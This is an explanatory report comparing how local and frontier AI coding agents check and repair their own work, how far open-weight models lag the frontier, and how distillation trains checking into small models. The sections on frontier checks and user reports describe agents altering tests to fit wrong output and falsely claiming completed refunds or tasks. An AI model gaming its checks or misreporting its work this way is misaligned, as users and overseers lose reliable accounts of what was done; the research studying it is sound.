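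A weak test can also contain information that the agent doesn't use. When a model writes several programs and several tests for the same task, the simplest way to choose a program is to take the one that passes the most tests. A method called CodeT also considers which programs pass the same tests. In *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026), using the same programs and tests, CodeT chose better than simple counting for the smaller models on a set of short Python tasks, but made little difference for models of 14 and 32 billion parameters.

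### From Qwen3.5 to Qwen3.6

The ten agents include two pairs of same-size models, each one generation apart, that show how much a new generation can change. In one pair, Qwen3.5-27B repaired 33% of the errors it detected, and Qwen3.6-27B repaired 55%. Initial accuracy rose from 21% to 32%, and final accuracy from 46% to 57%. The error detection rate fell from 66% to 63%, which would make sense if the newer model's errors were harder to find.

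Qwen3.6-27B also did better than Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a model from the previous generation with more than four times as many parameters. The larger model, which is too big for a gaming card, repaired 36% of its detected errors and solved 48% of the tasks.

The repair rates of Qwen3.6-27B and Qwen3.5-27B are harder to compare because they leave out runs without a candidate. Qwen3.6-27B produced a complete candidate in only 226 of its 267 runs, while Qwen3.5-27B did so in 263. If Qwen3.6-27B tended to produce none on the hardest tasks, the errors it had to repair may have been easier than its predecessor's.

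This can't explain the whole improvement. Even if the agent had produced a wrong candidate in all 41 missing runs, detected the error and failed to repair it, its repair rate would still have been about 38%. Final accuracy isn't affected, because it counts every run. Better checking of finished work can't help, though, in the 15% of runs where the model fails to complete an attempt.

The other pair, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, improved less. The repair rate rose from 25% to 31%, initial accuracy from 20% to 25%, and final accuracy from 38% to 45%. Each repair rate is based on about 130 to 140 detected errors, so a difference of five points could easily be due to chance. The 22-point rise in the 27B pair is much harder to explain by chance.

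The "A3B" in the name means that the model uses about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, whereas the 27B models use all of theirs. Repair may benefit from more computation per token, but two pairs of models from one developer aren't enough to establish that. Still, the models people choose for speed on a home computer may not be the ones in which repair improves fastest. Training can also raise these rates without a new generation of models, as Luo and colleagues found when they taught three of the small Qwen models to check and repair their own candidates.

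### The frontier's own checks

Even in software, where they can run tests, frontier agents miss many of their own errors. Hamdi and colleagues studied why agents hand in wrong work after testing it, using 249 runs in which an agent submitted a faulty finite element program. None of the six models was local. In 73% of the runs, the tests left out situations that mattered. For instance, GPT-5.6 Sol tested a program for vibrating solids only on a perfect cube, and the program failed on a distorted shape. In 70%, the agent relied on checking for properties that many wrong programs also have, such as a symmetric matrix.

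In 28.5% of the runs, the program and its tests contained the same error. Kimi K3, for example, misinterpreted a property of a material and calculated the expected answers from the same misinterpretation, so the program's output matched them even though most of the results were wrong. In a more troubling 12% of runs, the agent explained away a discrepancy or changed the test to fit. In one of these, Kimi K3 had a correct expected value, saw that its program produced a different one, and changed the expected value to match.

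Language models assigned these categories too, and three judges fully agreed on only 104 of the 249 runs. The sample also contains only failures, so it can't show how often good coverage prevented a failure. Still, most of the faults come from choosing the wrong things to test or expecting the wrong result. Few come from not running tests at all, which fits the near-universal checking in TerminalBench.

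Errors that a check misses do more damage when later work depends on them. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten frontier and large open-weight models chains of 20 requests for changes to real software projects, each building on the results of the last. The agents got no outside feedback on whether their work was correct. On average, they completed 51% of the chains, and their own tests barely lowered the chance that an error would go unnoticed.

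Cuadron and Gupta also asked each model to review finished work, half of it correct and half of it wrong. The models' verdicts were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The Claude models and most of the open-weight models were too lenient and accepted at least 77% of the wrong work. OpenAI's models were too strict and rejected 41% to 58% of the correct work.

Reviewing may have been especially hard here because the wrong items came from real runs in which an agent had submitted the work as finished, so the errors had already escaped one round of checking. In *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), ten agents extended a software feature in several stages. In the stage after a failed one, the agent never noticed the earlier error in 94.9% of cases, which may have the same explanation.

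None of these studies tested models that run on a home computer, so they can't show how far behind local models would be. They do suggest that local models may be only slightly worse than frontier agents at finding subtle errors, because frontier agents find so few. In TerminalBench, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 led because they got more right on the first attempt and fixed most of the errors their checks found.

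### What users report

People who use local models for their own work describe similar results, although each account reflects one person's tasks and standards. *Running local models is good now* (Boykis, June 2026) describes using Google's Gemma 4 26B-A4B as a coding agent on a 2022 Mac with 64 GB of memory. Boykis estimated, without measuring, that its agent loops had about 75% of the accuracy and speed of frontier models. The jobs included splitting a Python script into modules and writing unit tests, which Boykis says local models could not do six months earlier.

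These were fairly simple jobs, on which a model's first attempt is likely to be good and a passed check is stronger evidence that the work is correct. For safety, Boykis ran the agent in a closed-off environment and did not let it execute Python, so it couldn't run the programs it had written. What a local agent can check depends on what its owner permits as well as on the model.

Ellis (2026) is more cautious in *Local Qwen isn't a worse Opus, it's a different tool*. Ellis runs a small software company and uses Qwen models on a workstation graphics card that paid for itself within two or three months, but doesn't trust them to work unsupervised. Ellis says their worst faults are getting stuck in endless loops and making things up, and that these show up most when quantization shrinks a model to fit a consumer card.

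A model caught in a loop may never get to check a finished solution. Such loops could be one reason Qwen3.6-27B so often failed to produce a candidate in TerminalBench, but Luo and colleagues don't report what happened in those runs. Ellis also doubts that benchmark scores carry over to the company's own work. Qwen3.6-27B scores 77.2% on SWE-bench Verified, against 88.6% for Claude Opus 4.8, but that benchmark uses Python projects, while Ellis's company writes distributed systems in Go.

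An agent that reports success on unfinished work is worse for the user than one that loops, because the user can see that a looping agent is stuck. Large models often make such false reports. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) studied records of eight large models handling simulated customer-service requests. In 616 of 1,730 failed conversations, the model claimed to have completed an action, such as a refund, that it had not carried out. This happened in 45% of failures in airline tasks and 47% in retail, but only 3% in telecommunications, where the simulated customer could also check the result.

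One developer's small test found the same behaviour in a browser agent built on Mistral Small, an open-weight model that has versions small enough to run locally. The agent attempted four simple tasks 20 times each, and a separate program inspected the web page afterwards. The agent logged in to a site all 20 times. On the other three tasks, it falsely reported success in 50 of 60 runs and never reported that it had failed. A larger open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, falsely reported success in 41 of 60.

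When the developer deliberately broke the login session halfway through, the login page reappeared, and Mistral Small reported the problem in 18 of 20 runs. It could recognise a failure that changed the whole page, but it missed a wrong count or an extra deletion.

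## How long earlier capabilities took to reach open and local models

The best open-weight models of 2026 matched closed models that were two to eight months old, depending on the test. The best local models of spring 2026 matched frontier models from roughly five months to a year earlier. These lags come from overall scores, which depend on both the quality of a model's first attempts and how well it checks and repairs them, so the lag in self-verification alone could be shorter or longer.

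### Measuring a lag

To calculate a lag, an analyst takes an open-weight model's score and looks for the first closed model that reached it. If C(t) is the best score of any closed model available on date t, and an open-weight model with score s comes out on date r, then

lag at release = r − (first date t on which C(t) ≥ s)

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) applied this method to the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on one scale. Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. On 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

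A lag measured this way grows by one day every day and falls only when a better open-weight model appears. Suppose a new open leader comes out every three months, and each is two months behind at release. The lag then climbs from two months to five before it drops. The average lag is two months if measured only on release dates, but three and a half months if measured every day. The daily average is more useful to someone choosing a model on an ordinary day.

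The measured lag also depends on which models an analyst includes. Amazon's Ergo, the highest-scoring American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December, four weeks after those of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Among earlier releases, Raschka puts Llama 3.1 405B at 71 days, DeepSeek-R1 at 130 and Kimi K3 at 95. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind, so the lag in this series did not fall steadily between July 2024 and November 2026.

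All these figures describe gaps that open-weight models have already closed. Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 368 in early December 2026, and no open-weight model had matched it. Kimi K3.1 Pro took 93 days to match an earlier, lower score, which doesn't predict how long an open-weight model will take to reach 368. Laboratories may also have reached the same scores with private models well before the release dates.

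### Deciding when a model has caught up

Benchmark scores are uncertain, so an analyst has to decide how close an open-weight model must come to a closed one to count as having caught up. Epoch AI based its May 2026 estimate of a four-month lag on its Capabilities Index. It resampled the benchmark results many times and recalculated the index each time. Epoch counted an open-weight model as having caught up with an older closed model if it scored higher in at least 5% of these recalculations.

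This rule is generous to open-weight models, since one can count as having caught up even if the closed model is ahead in up to 95% of the recalculations. When Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the average lag rose from four months to six.

The gap in points also fits the longer figure better. From January to May 2026, the best closed model led the best open-weight one by an average of 8 points. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has advanced by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that pace, the frontier takes about seven months to gain 8 points.

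In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had lagged by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months, and that the average gap was 7 points. Its later estimate of four months is well inside that interval, and Epoch calculated it differently, so the two figures don't show that open-weight models fell further behind.

The lag also varied widely around the earlier average. Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to match GPT-4, and it counted as a match only because its score of 125 was not significantly below GPT-4's 126.

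### Tests that developers can't see

Epoch expects its estimate to be too low, partly because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose tasks developers can't see. Developers can raise a model's score on a public benchmark by training it on similar tasks, but the improvement may not carry over to other work. Closed laboratories can do this too, but Epoch thinks it plausible that open-weight developers do it more aggressively.

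The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was much further behind the frontier than DeepSeek's own figures indicated. By those figures, the model was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out about two months earlier. CAISI (2026) ran its own tests, some of them private, and put the model level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly.

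CAISI combined the tests with a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − δⱼ)))

The analysts estimate the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit the observed results, then convert the abilities to a scale on which a 200-point lead triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

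CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) examined the large open-weight model that had matched GPT-5.5 in the TerminalBench study by Luo and colleagues. The table combines results from the two CAISI evaluations. GPQA Diamond is a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. In PortBench, an agent rewrites a command-line program in another programming language, and hidden tests grade the new version.

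| Benchmark | Public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Yes | 90% | 91% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Yes | 74% | 75% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench | No | 44% | 42% | 60% | 78% |

GLM-5.2 is within six points of GPT-5.5 on the two public benchmarks but 36 points behind on PortBench. DeepSeek V4 Pro shows the same pattern. It also trailed Opus 4.6, 46% to 63%, on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning whose tasks only a few outside parties may have seen.

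Secrecy may not explain the whole difference. Porting a program is a larger job than fixing one reported bug, and scores can't differ much on a test where every model gets above 70%. Comparing public and private versions of the same test would have separated these explanations, but CAISI did not do this.

PortBench is particularly relevant to self-verification because the agent has the original program as a reference, so a careful agent could compare the two programs' behaviour and repair the differences. GLM-5.2 kept up with GPT-5.5 on TerminalBench, which is public, but the open-weight models' weak results on PortBench are a reason not to assume that it would do the same on unfamiliar work.

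### One model, several lags

Results for GLM-5.2, released on 16 June 2026, depend heavily on the choice of test. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tested the model, on computer security. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared 70 short tasks, each requiring a particular skill, with simulated attacks on whole computer networks.

| Test | Closed model with a similar result | Lag of GLM-5.2 |
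|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench 2.1 | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | At least 2 months |
| AISI's short security tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | 4 months |
| CAISI's overall score | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |
| AISI's network attack | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |

The TerminalBench figure is a minimum because Luo and colleagues tested only two closed models, and an earlier closed model may have reached the same score.

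The network attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on the short tasks, but on the network attack it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not at the frontier in security. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has few such simulations. It also can't tell whether the models lacked a particular security skill or the ability to keep a long plan going.

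If lags are longer on long tasks, local agents will take longer to catch up with frontier agents. The difference of about three months for GLM-5.2 suggests that lags measured on short questions underestimate the lag on long tasks.

AISI found that the security lag had narrowed. It was 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, and 4 to 7 months for the two newer ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a later estimate, from October 2026, that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on security tasks. The two organisations used different tests, so the later estimate doesn't show that the lag widened again, but it gives no sign of further narrowing.

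AISI had warned that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would match the large advances that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. That summer, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model performed significantly below the newest frontier models.

Lags of about half a year also appear in very different areas. Epoch found that open-weight models trailed by about seven months on a test in which models reason about photographs of partly assembled IKEA furniture. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz guessed that the model was six months behind the frontier overall and thought the gap was at least four. Mowshowitz judged the model closer to the frontier in its later stages of training than in its pre-training. If that is right, it is mildly encouraging for self-verification,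 which developers can teach in those later stages.

### Does every generation catch up twice as fast?

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), of the research firm SemiAnalysis, make a much stronger claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*. They divide the history of language models into three eras and conclude that the time open-weight models take to match an era's first closed model halves from one era to the next. They argue that no single set of benchmarks can cover the whole period, because developers improve on a benchmark until it no longer separates the models. So they chose new tests for each era, ran most of them themselves and averaged the results.

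The tests for the first era, early scaling, cover school mathematics, trivia and short programs. Those for the reasoning era include competition mathematics and very hard expert questions. The agentic era has four benchmarks of longer work, including TerminalBench and web research.

The table lists the model that began each era and the open-weight model that matched it. The last two columns compare the catch-up time with the average interval between frontier releases in that era, which Cloutier and colleagues also report.

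| Era | First closed model | Open-weight match | Catch-up time | Interval between frontier releases | Catch-up time in intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | 17–20 months | 213 days | 2.4–2.8 |
| Reasoning | o1-preview | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 8.5 months | 120 days | 2.2 |
| Agentic | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months | 51 days | 2.9 |

The first catch-up time depends on whether it is measured from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 or from GPT-3.5 Turbo's release to developers in March 2023. Either way, catch-up times roughly halve from one era to the next.

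The last column shows that in every era, open-weight models took between two and three frontier releases to match the first model. They caught up in fewer months, but closed laboratories were also releasing models about four times as often as in the first era. When Kimi K2.6 overtook Opus 4.5 on 20 April 2026, Anthropic had already released Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Mowshowitz made a similar point about Kimi K3, writing that "the months are denser now" although the lag was fewer months than before.

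The pattern also depends on which model is taken to start the third era. Cloutier and colleagues chose Opus 4.5 because experts generally regard it as the first reliable agent, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released 17 days later, did better on their own tests. The first open-weight model to match GPT-5.2 was GLM-5.2, six months later. If the era starts with GPT-5.2, the lag fell from 8.5 months to six, which is well short of halving.

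Using a different index also changes the lag for the second era. Counting back Raschka's 130 days from the release of DeepSeek-R1 gives 12 September 2024, the day OpenAI released o1-preview. On that index, an open-weight model matched the first reasoning model in 4.3 months. Cloutier and colleagues count 8.5 months because they wait for an improved version of R1. If the lag was 4.3 months in the second era and 4.8 in the third, it did not halve.

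The data suggest that open-weight developers now copy a new kind of capability within months, whereas the first one took them well over a year. Three eras give only two comparisons, however, which is little evidence for a general law. Self-verification by agents belongs to the latest era, and large open-weight models seem to have acquired it about as fast as other agent skills.

Cloutier and colleagues warn against reading too much into benchmark scores. Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on their combined score, yet they preferred Fable 5 for their daily work, partly because of the software Anthropic has built around it. They also note that closed laboratories may hold back a finished model for safety testing. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, so its lead would have been that much longer if counted from the end of training.

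### From a large model to one graphics card

Local models face the additional constraint of memory. The estimate of 6 to 12 months that Epoch AI published in August 2025 combines four measures, and the results differ a good deal:

| Measure | Average lag of models that fit on one gaming card |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | 7.4 months |
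| LM Arena | 12.4 months |

MMLU-Pro is a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. On LM Arena, people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. The upper end of Epoch's range comes entirely from these votes, which may be closer to ordinary use than a test is. The small models' LM Arena scores were rising by 125 points a year, against 80 for frontier models, so this lag, the longest of the four, may have shrunk since.

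Epoch fitted a straight line to the best scores in each group over time and took the average distance between the two lines. This smooths out the jumps from new releases, but it means the figures don't refer to particular pairs of models. The four measures mostly test answers to questions, so they give little information about agents.

The 40-billion-parameter limit also assumes a short text. Epoch allowed for about 8,000 tokens, which take up 6.6 GiB of a 32 GB card. Under the same assumptions, 20,000 tokens would take up about 15 GiB, leaving room for a model of only about 25 billion parameters. An agent that reads source files, runs tests and studies error messages can easily need 20,000 tokens. Some techniques store the text more compactly, but the lag for agents on one card may be longer than Epoch's figures suggest.

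Alibaba's models show more directly how coding ability moved from large models to small ones. In February 2026 the company's best open-weight model was Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which is far too large for a gaming graphics card. Alibaba Cloud reports that Qwen3.6-27B, released around April, beat the larger model on every major coding benchmark in the comparison. The margin was small on SWE-bench Verified (77.2% to 76.2%) and larger on Terminal-Bench 2.0 (59.3% to 52.5%).

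Alibaba took about two months to match its flagship's coding scores with a model that has one-fifteenth as many parameters. These are the company's own results on public benchmarks, and the earlier flagship was not the best open-weight model. But limited memory alone evidently doesn't delay every skill by many months.

### Where the Qwen3.6 models stand

Agent benchmarks can identify the older frontier models that local models have matched. *Qwen3.6 27B UD MLX 6bit*, a page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, reproduces Alibaba's own results.

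| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (closed) | 59.3% | 80.9% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (local) | 59.3% | 77.2% | 53.5% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (local) | 51.5% | 73.4% | 49.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B (local) | 42.9% | 52.0% | 35.7% |

Qwen3.6-27B matched Opus 4.5's score of 59.3% on Terminal-Bench about five months after Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The lag could be longer, because Opus 4.5 is the only closed model in the comparison and an earlier one may have reached that score first. On both versions of SWE-bench, Qwen3.6-27B scored nearly four points lower than Opus 4.5, so the lag there would also be at least five months.

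Alibaba has an interest in a flattering comparison, but Luo and colleagues independently measured 57% for Qwen3.6-27B on a slightly later version of Terminal-Bench, which is close to Alibaba's figure. For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B they measured 45%, compared with Alibaba's 51.5%. They did not test Opus 4.5, so the tie with Anthropic's model still depends on Alibaba's numbers.

Local models of similar size can perform very differently. Gemma 4 31B is slightly larger than Qwen3.6-27B but scored 16 points lower on Terminal-Bench and 25 points lower on SWE-bench Verified. Estimates of how far local models lag behind the frontier usually describe the best local model for a given task, so other local models may be much further behind.

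On Terminal-Bench, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored between Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model from September 2025. The Decoder lists Sonnet 4.5 at 49.4% on what appears to be the same test. Qwen's position between the two models implies a lag of roughly five to seven months.

Epoch's broader index suggests a longer lag, of about a year. Alibaba Cloud offers Qwen3.6-35B-A3B through its own service as qwen3.6-flash, and Epoch scores Qwen 3.6 Flash at 145.2. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.6 in March 2025, and OpenAI's o3 scored above 147 in April 2025.

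The index has a wide uncertainty range, 142 to 152 for the Qwen model, so Epoch's generous rule for catching up would give a shorter lag. The hosted version may also differ slightly from the one people download. Still, we would expect a difference of this kind if Alibaba had concentrated on coding agents or tuned the model to well-known agent benchmarks. Alibaba has since released Qwen4-35B-A3B, so these results describe last spring's local models rather than the newest ones.

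Equal scores on an agent benchmark don't imply equal skill at self-verification. To measure the lag in self-verification, researchers would need to replay older frontier models, such as Opus 4.5, as Luo and colleagues did with newer ones, and find the earliest one to reach Qwen3.6-27B's repair rate of 55%. The two closed models they tested came out at about the same time as Qwen3.6-27B and had repair rates above 70%, so a lag exists, but their data don't show how long it is.

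### What a steady lag means for long tasks

A lag in months says little about which jobs a model can do. Researchers often measure this with a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length means the time a skilled human would need. If the frontier's horizon doubles every D months and another model follows the same path L months behind, the frontier's horizon is longer by a factor of

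2^(L/D)

Lyptus Research applied time horizons to computer security. According to The Decoder, Lyptus found that frontier models' horizon had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024 and that open-weight models were also about 5.7 months behind. The open-weight models' horizon was therefore about half as long, or about an hour and a half when the best closed models reached three hours.

Progress on software tasks may now be faster. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that horizons on its largely software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The same lag costs more at that pace:

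| Lag | Frontier horizon longer by, if it doubles every 5.7 months | If it doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.6 times | 2.2 times |
| 6 months | 2.1 times | 3.2 times |
| 9 months | 3.0 times | 5.7 times |
| 12 months | 4.3 times | 10 times |

Suppose the best closed model can handle 24-hour tasks, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. A local model one year behind would handle tasks of about 2.4 hours. A year later it would handle 24-hour tasks, but the best closed model would handle tasks of about 240 hours. Both models improve at the same proportional rate, and the local model's owner can hand over much longer jobs than before, but the gap in hours keeps growing.

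These figures assume that the lag is the same for short and long tasks, but AISI's results suggest it is longer for long ones. At the faster pace, GLM-5.2's four-month lag on short tasks would make the frontier's horizon 2.2 times as long, and its lag of nearly seven months on the network attack would make it almost four times as long. Horizons also depend on how much text a model may generate. In the Lyptus tests, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when its limit rose from two million tokens to ten million, so a local model on a slow computer may fall short of its potential horizon.

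A simple model connects the horizon to self-verification. Suppose an agent makes errors at a steady rate, and any error it fails to correct ruins the task. If λ is the number of uncorrected errors per hour, a task of t hours succeeds with probability e^(−λt). The horizon is the length at which this probability is one half:

H = ln 2 / λ

Halving the uncorrected errors therefore doubles the horizon. An agent that corrects 30% of its errors would have to correct 68% to make its horizon 2.2 times as long through checking and repair alone, which would make up a four-month lag at the faster pace. To make up a one-year lag, it would have to correct 93%.

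Real errors don't occur at a steady rate, and some do little harm. But no agent in the TerminalBench study came near 93%. A local model a year behind is unlikely to make up the difference by checking alone. It would also have to make fewer mistakes in its first attempts.

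## How checking behaviour is trained into smaller models

A small model can learn to check and repair its work better without getting larger. In one experiment from September 2026, training on about 7,500 examples with eight chips raised a 27-billion-parameter model's TerminalBench score by 17 points, putting it ahead of the next generation of the same model. Developers use two main methods. In distillation, a small model (the student) learns from a stronger one (the teacher). In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and a program scores the results. Both often improve a model's answers, but neither reliably improves its checking unless developers design the training for that purpose.

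### Why copying a teacher's whole run falls short

The simplest way to distil an agent is to train the student on the teacher's complete runs. The teacher solves a task in a terminal while a program records every command and result. The student then trains to predict the teacher's part of the record, one token at a time. The record includes the teacher's checks, so we might expect the student to learn to check its work too.

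But the teacher in these records is checking its own work, and GLM-5.2 makes fewer and probably subtler errors than a model like Qwen3.5-9B. For example, the small model might often write scripts that read the wrong file. The teacher seldom makes that mistake, so its runs contain few examples of noticing and fixing it. The student learns to check and repair solutions like GLM-5.2's, but then has to work with its own. The same problem occurs in other kinds of imitation learning, where a learner that has seen only an expert's behaviour doesn't know what to do in situations the expert never got into.

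Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, trained Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on wrong answers to mathematics problems paired with correct ones. The model had produced the wrong answers itself before training. As training went on, it corrected more of the errors in a fixed set of its old answers but fewer of the errors in the answers it was now writing, so even a model's own mistakes can become outdated as training data.

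### Letting the student make the mistakes

Luo and colleagues built their training method, student-conditioned verification distillation, around this problem. It has five steps:

1. The student works on a task until it has a complete candidate solution, right or wrong.
2. GLM-5.2 takes over the session, with the student's full history and the computer as the student left it. An extra instruction tells it to check the candidate, repair any defects and check again.
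3. The task's official grader tests the final result, and the researchers discard the run if it fails.
4. They delete the extra instruction from the record.
5. The student trains on the record, but only GLM-5.2's part counts toward the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce.

The loss is

L(θ) = −E[ Σ log π_θ(aₜ | x, τ_<t) ], summed over steps t from t_c to T − 1

where x is the task, aₜ is the teacher's action at step t, and τ_<t is everything that happened before that step. The student, with parameters θ, gives the teacher's action the probability π_θ. E is the average over the runs that the researchers kept. If the student gives an action a probability of 10%, that action adds about 2.3 to the loss, and raising the probability to 50% cuts this to about 0.7.

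The sum starts at t_c, the point where the student's candidate was complete. The student's own steps therefore add nothing to the loss, so training doesn't encourage the student to repeat its mistakes. Those steps are still part of τ_<t, so the student learns how the teacher responded to them. Runs in which the candidate was already correct also stay in the data, so the student learns to confirm a good solution and stop.

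The extra instruction is long and addresses several faults that Hamdi and colleagues found in frontier agents' tests. GLM-5.2 must list what the task requires, disregard earlier claims of success, and avoid deriving the expected result from the program it is testing. When a check fails, it must determine whether the solution or the check is wrong, and it may not weaken a requirement to pass. Because the researchers remove the instruction before training, the student learns to behave this way without it.

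### Gains on one benchmark, losses on another

Luo and colleagues compared their method with whole-run distillation on three students. They began with 11,806 public terminal tasks and kept those on which both methods had produced a successful run, so that each student trained on the same tasks with both methods. This left 7,419 to 7,573 examples per student. The training ran on eight Nvidia H200 chips, which fit in a single server. The teacher was an open-weight model, so the method doesn't need access to a closed one.

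| Student | Training | TerminalBench 2.1 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | None added | 26.6% | 62.0% |
| | Whole-run | 27.7% | 36.1% |
| | Student-conditioned | 36.3% | 59.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | None added | 46.4% | 70.5% |
| | Whole-run | 55.1% | 64.1% |
| | Student-conditioned | 63.3% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | None added | 38.2% | 65.7% |
| | Whole-run | 45.3% | 53.5% |
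| | Student-conditioned | 49.8% | 70.0% |

On TerminalBench, student-conditioned distillation raised the three scores by 9.7, 16.9 and 11.6 points. The 27B student closed about half the gap to its teacher, which scored 78.7%. It also outscored its successor, Qwen3.6-27B, which scored 57%. The 9B student closed only about a fifth of the gap, so very small models may have less to gain.

SWE-bench Verified, which the researchers ran in a different harness, shows whether training on terminal tasks harmed other abilities. All three students scored lower after whole-run distillation, the 9B model by 26 points. A likely reason is that copying whole runs changes how the student does everything, from exploring files to writing code, and replaces habits that suited it with a larger model's. Student-conditioned distillation lowered the 9B model's score by two points and raised the other two models'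 scores.

Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on four sets of runs to test whether it matters whose mistakes the teacher repairs. The teacher, GLM-5.2, checked and repaired the work in all four sets, but the model that wrote the first part of the runs differed from set to set. Qwen3.5-9B scored 33.3% after training on runs it had started itself, 31.5% and 31.8% after training on runs started by two other Qwen models, and 29.2% after training on runs started by GLM-5.2.

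The scores fall in the order the explanation predicts, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The researchers ran the benchmark three times for each set, and when other Qwen models wrote the first parts, the scores varied by four or five points between runs. Only the four-point difference between the student's own work and the teacher's is clear, and repeating the training might change that. This difference is also only about half of the 8.6-point advantage over whole-run distillation in the main comparison. The rest could come from leaving the first part out of the loss, regardless of which model wrote it.

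### Better checks or better programming?

The training was meant to improve checking and repair after the first attempt, but it also improved first attempts. Averaged over the three student models, the share of tasks solved at the first attempt rose by 5.5 points, and the net gain from checking and repair rose by 7.2 points, from 19.7 to 27.0.

Luo and colleagues suggest that learning to verify may influence earlier decisions. A simpler possibility is that the student learned programming from GLM-5.2's repairs as it would from any other good code. Whole-run distillation trained the students directly on the teacher's first attempts, but by subtraction it improved their own first attempts by only about 1.4 points on average. A small model may learn more about programming from a teacher's repairs to its own program than from a different program written by the teacher.

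Some of the increase in later repairs could have the same cause. Before training, the three students turned a net 24% of their unsuccessful first attempts into successes, counting runs without a candidate as unsuccessful. That rose to about 35% after training, compared with about 61% for GLM-5.2. These figures don't show how much of the improvement came from noticing more errors and how much from fixing them better.

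### A teacher that marks the work

A teacher can also help without doing any of the task. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-OPD*, let the student finish the whole run and then had the teacher read the record. For each token the student wrote, the teacher calculated how likely it would have been to write the same one. In the simpler of two versions, the training signal for a token y is

A = log q(y) − log p(y)

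where p is the student's probability and q is the teacher's. If the student gave a token a probability of 50% and the teacher would have given it 5%, A is about −2.3, and training makes the token less likely in that situation. Researchers call this on-policy distillation, because the lessons concern situations that the student's own behaviour (its policy) leads to.

The student was again Qwen3.5-9B, and the teacher was Qwen3.6-27B, also a local model. Marking the student's runs in this way raised its scores on three software benchmarks by 2.0 to 3.8 points. When the student instead copied the teacher's whole runs, all three scores fell by 1.4 to 3.1 points.

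He and colleagues left the teacher's failed runs in the data, and they expect that removing these would have recovered part of the loss. Luo and colleagues removed failed runs and still saw large falls on SWE-bench Verified, so failed runs can't be the whole explanation. The falls were much smaller in the newer study, perhaps because its training tasks resembled the benchmarks more closely.

On-policy distillation normally requires fresh runs throughout training, since the student keeps changing. He and colleagues found that they could collect the runs once at the start, which cut computing time by 59% to 73% and still improved the student. In one version of the method, they also saw a student from the GLM family begin to repeat itself severely while its loss kept falling, so a developer watching only the loss would have missed the problem.

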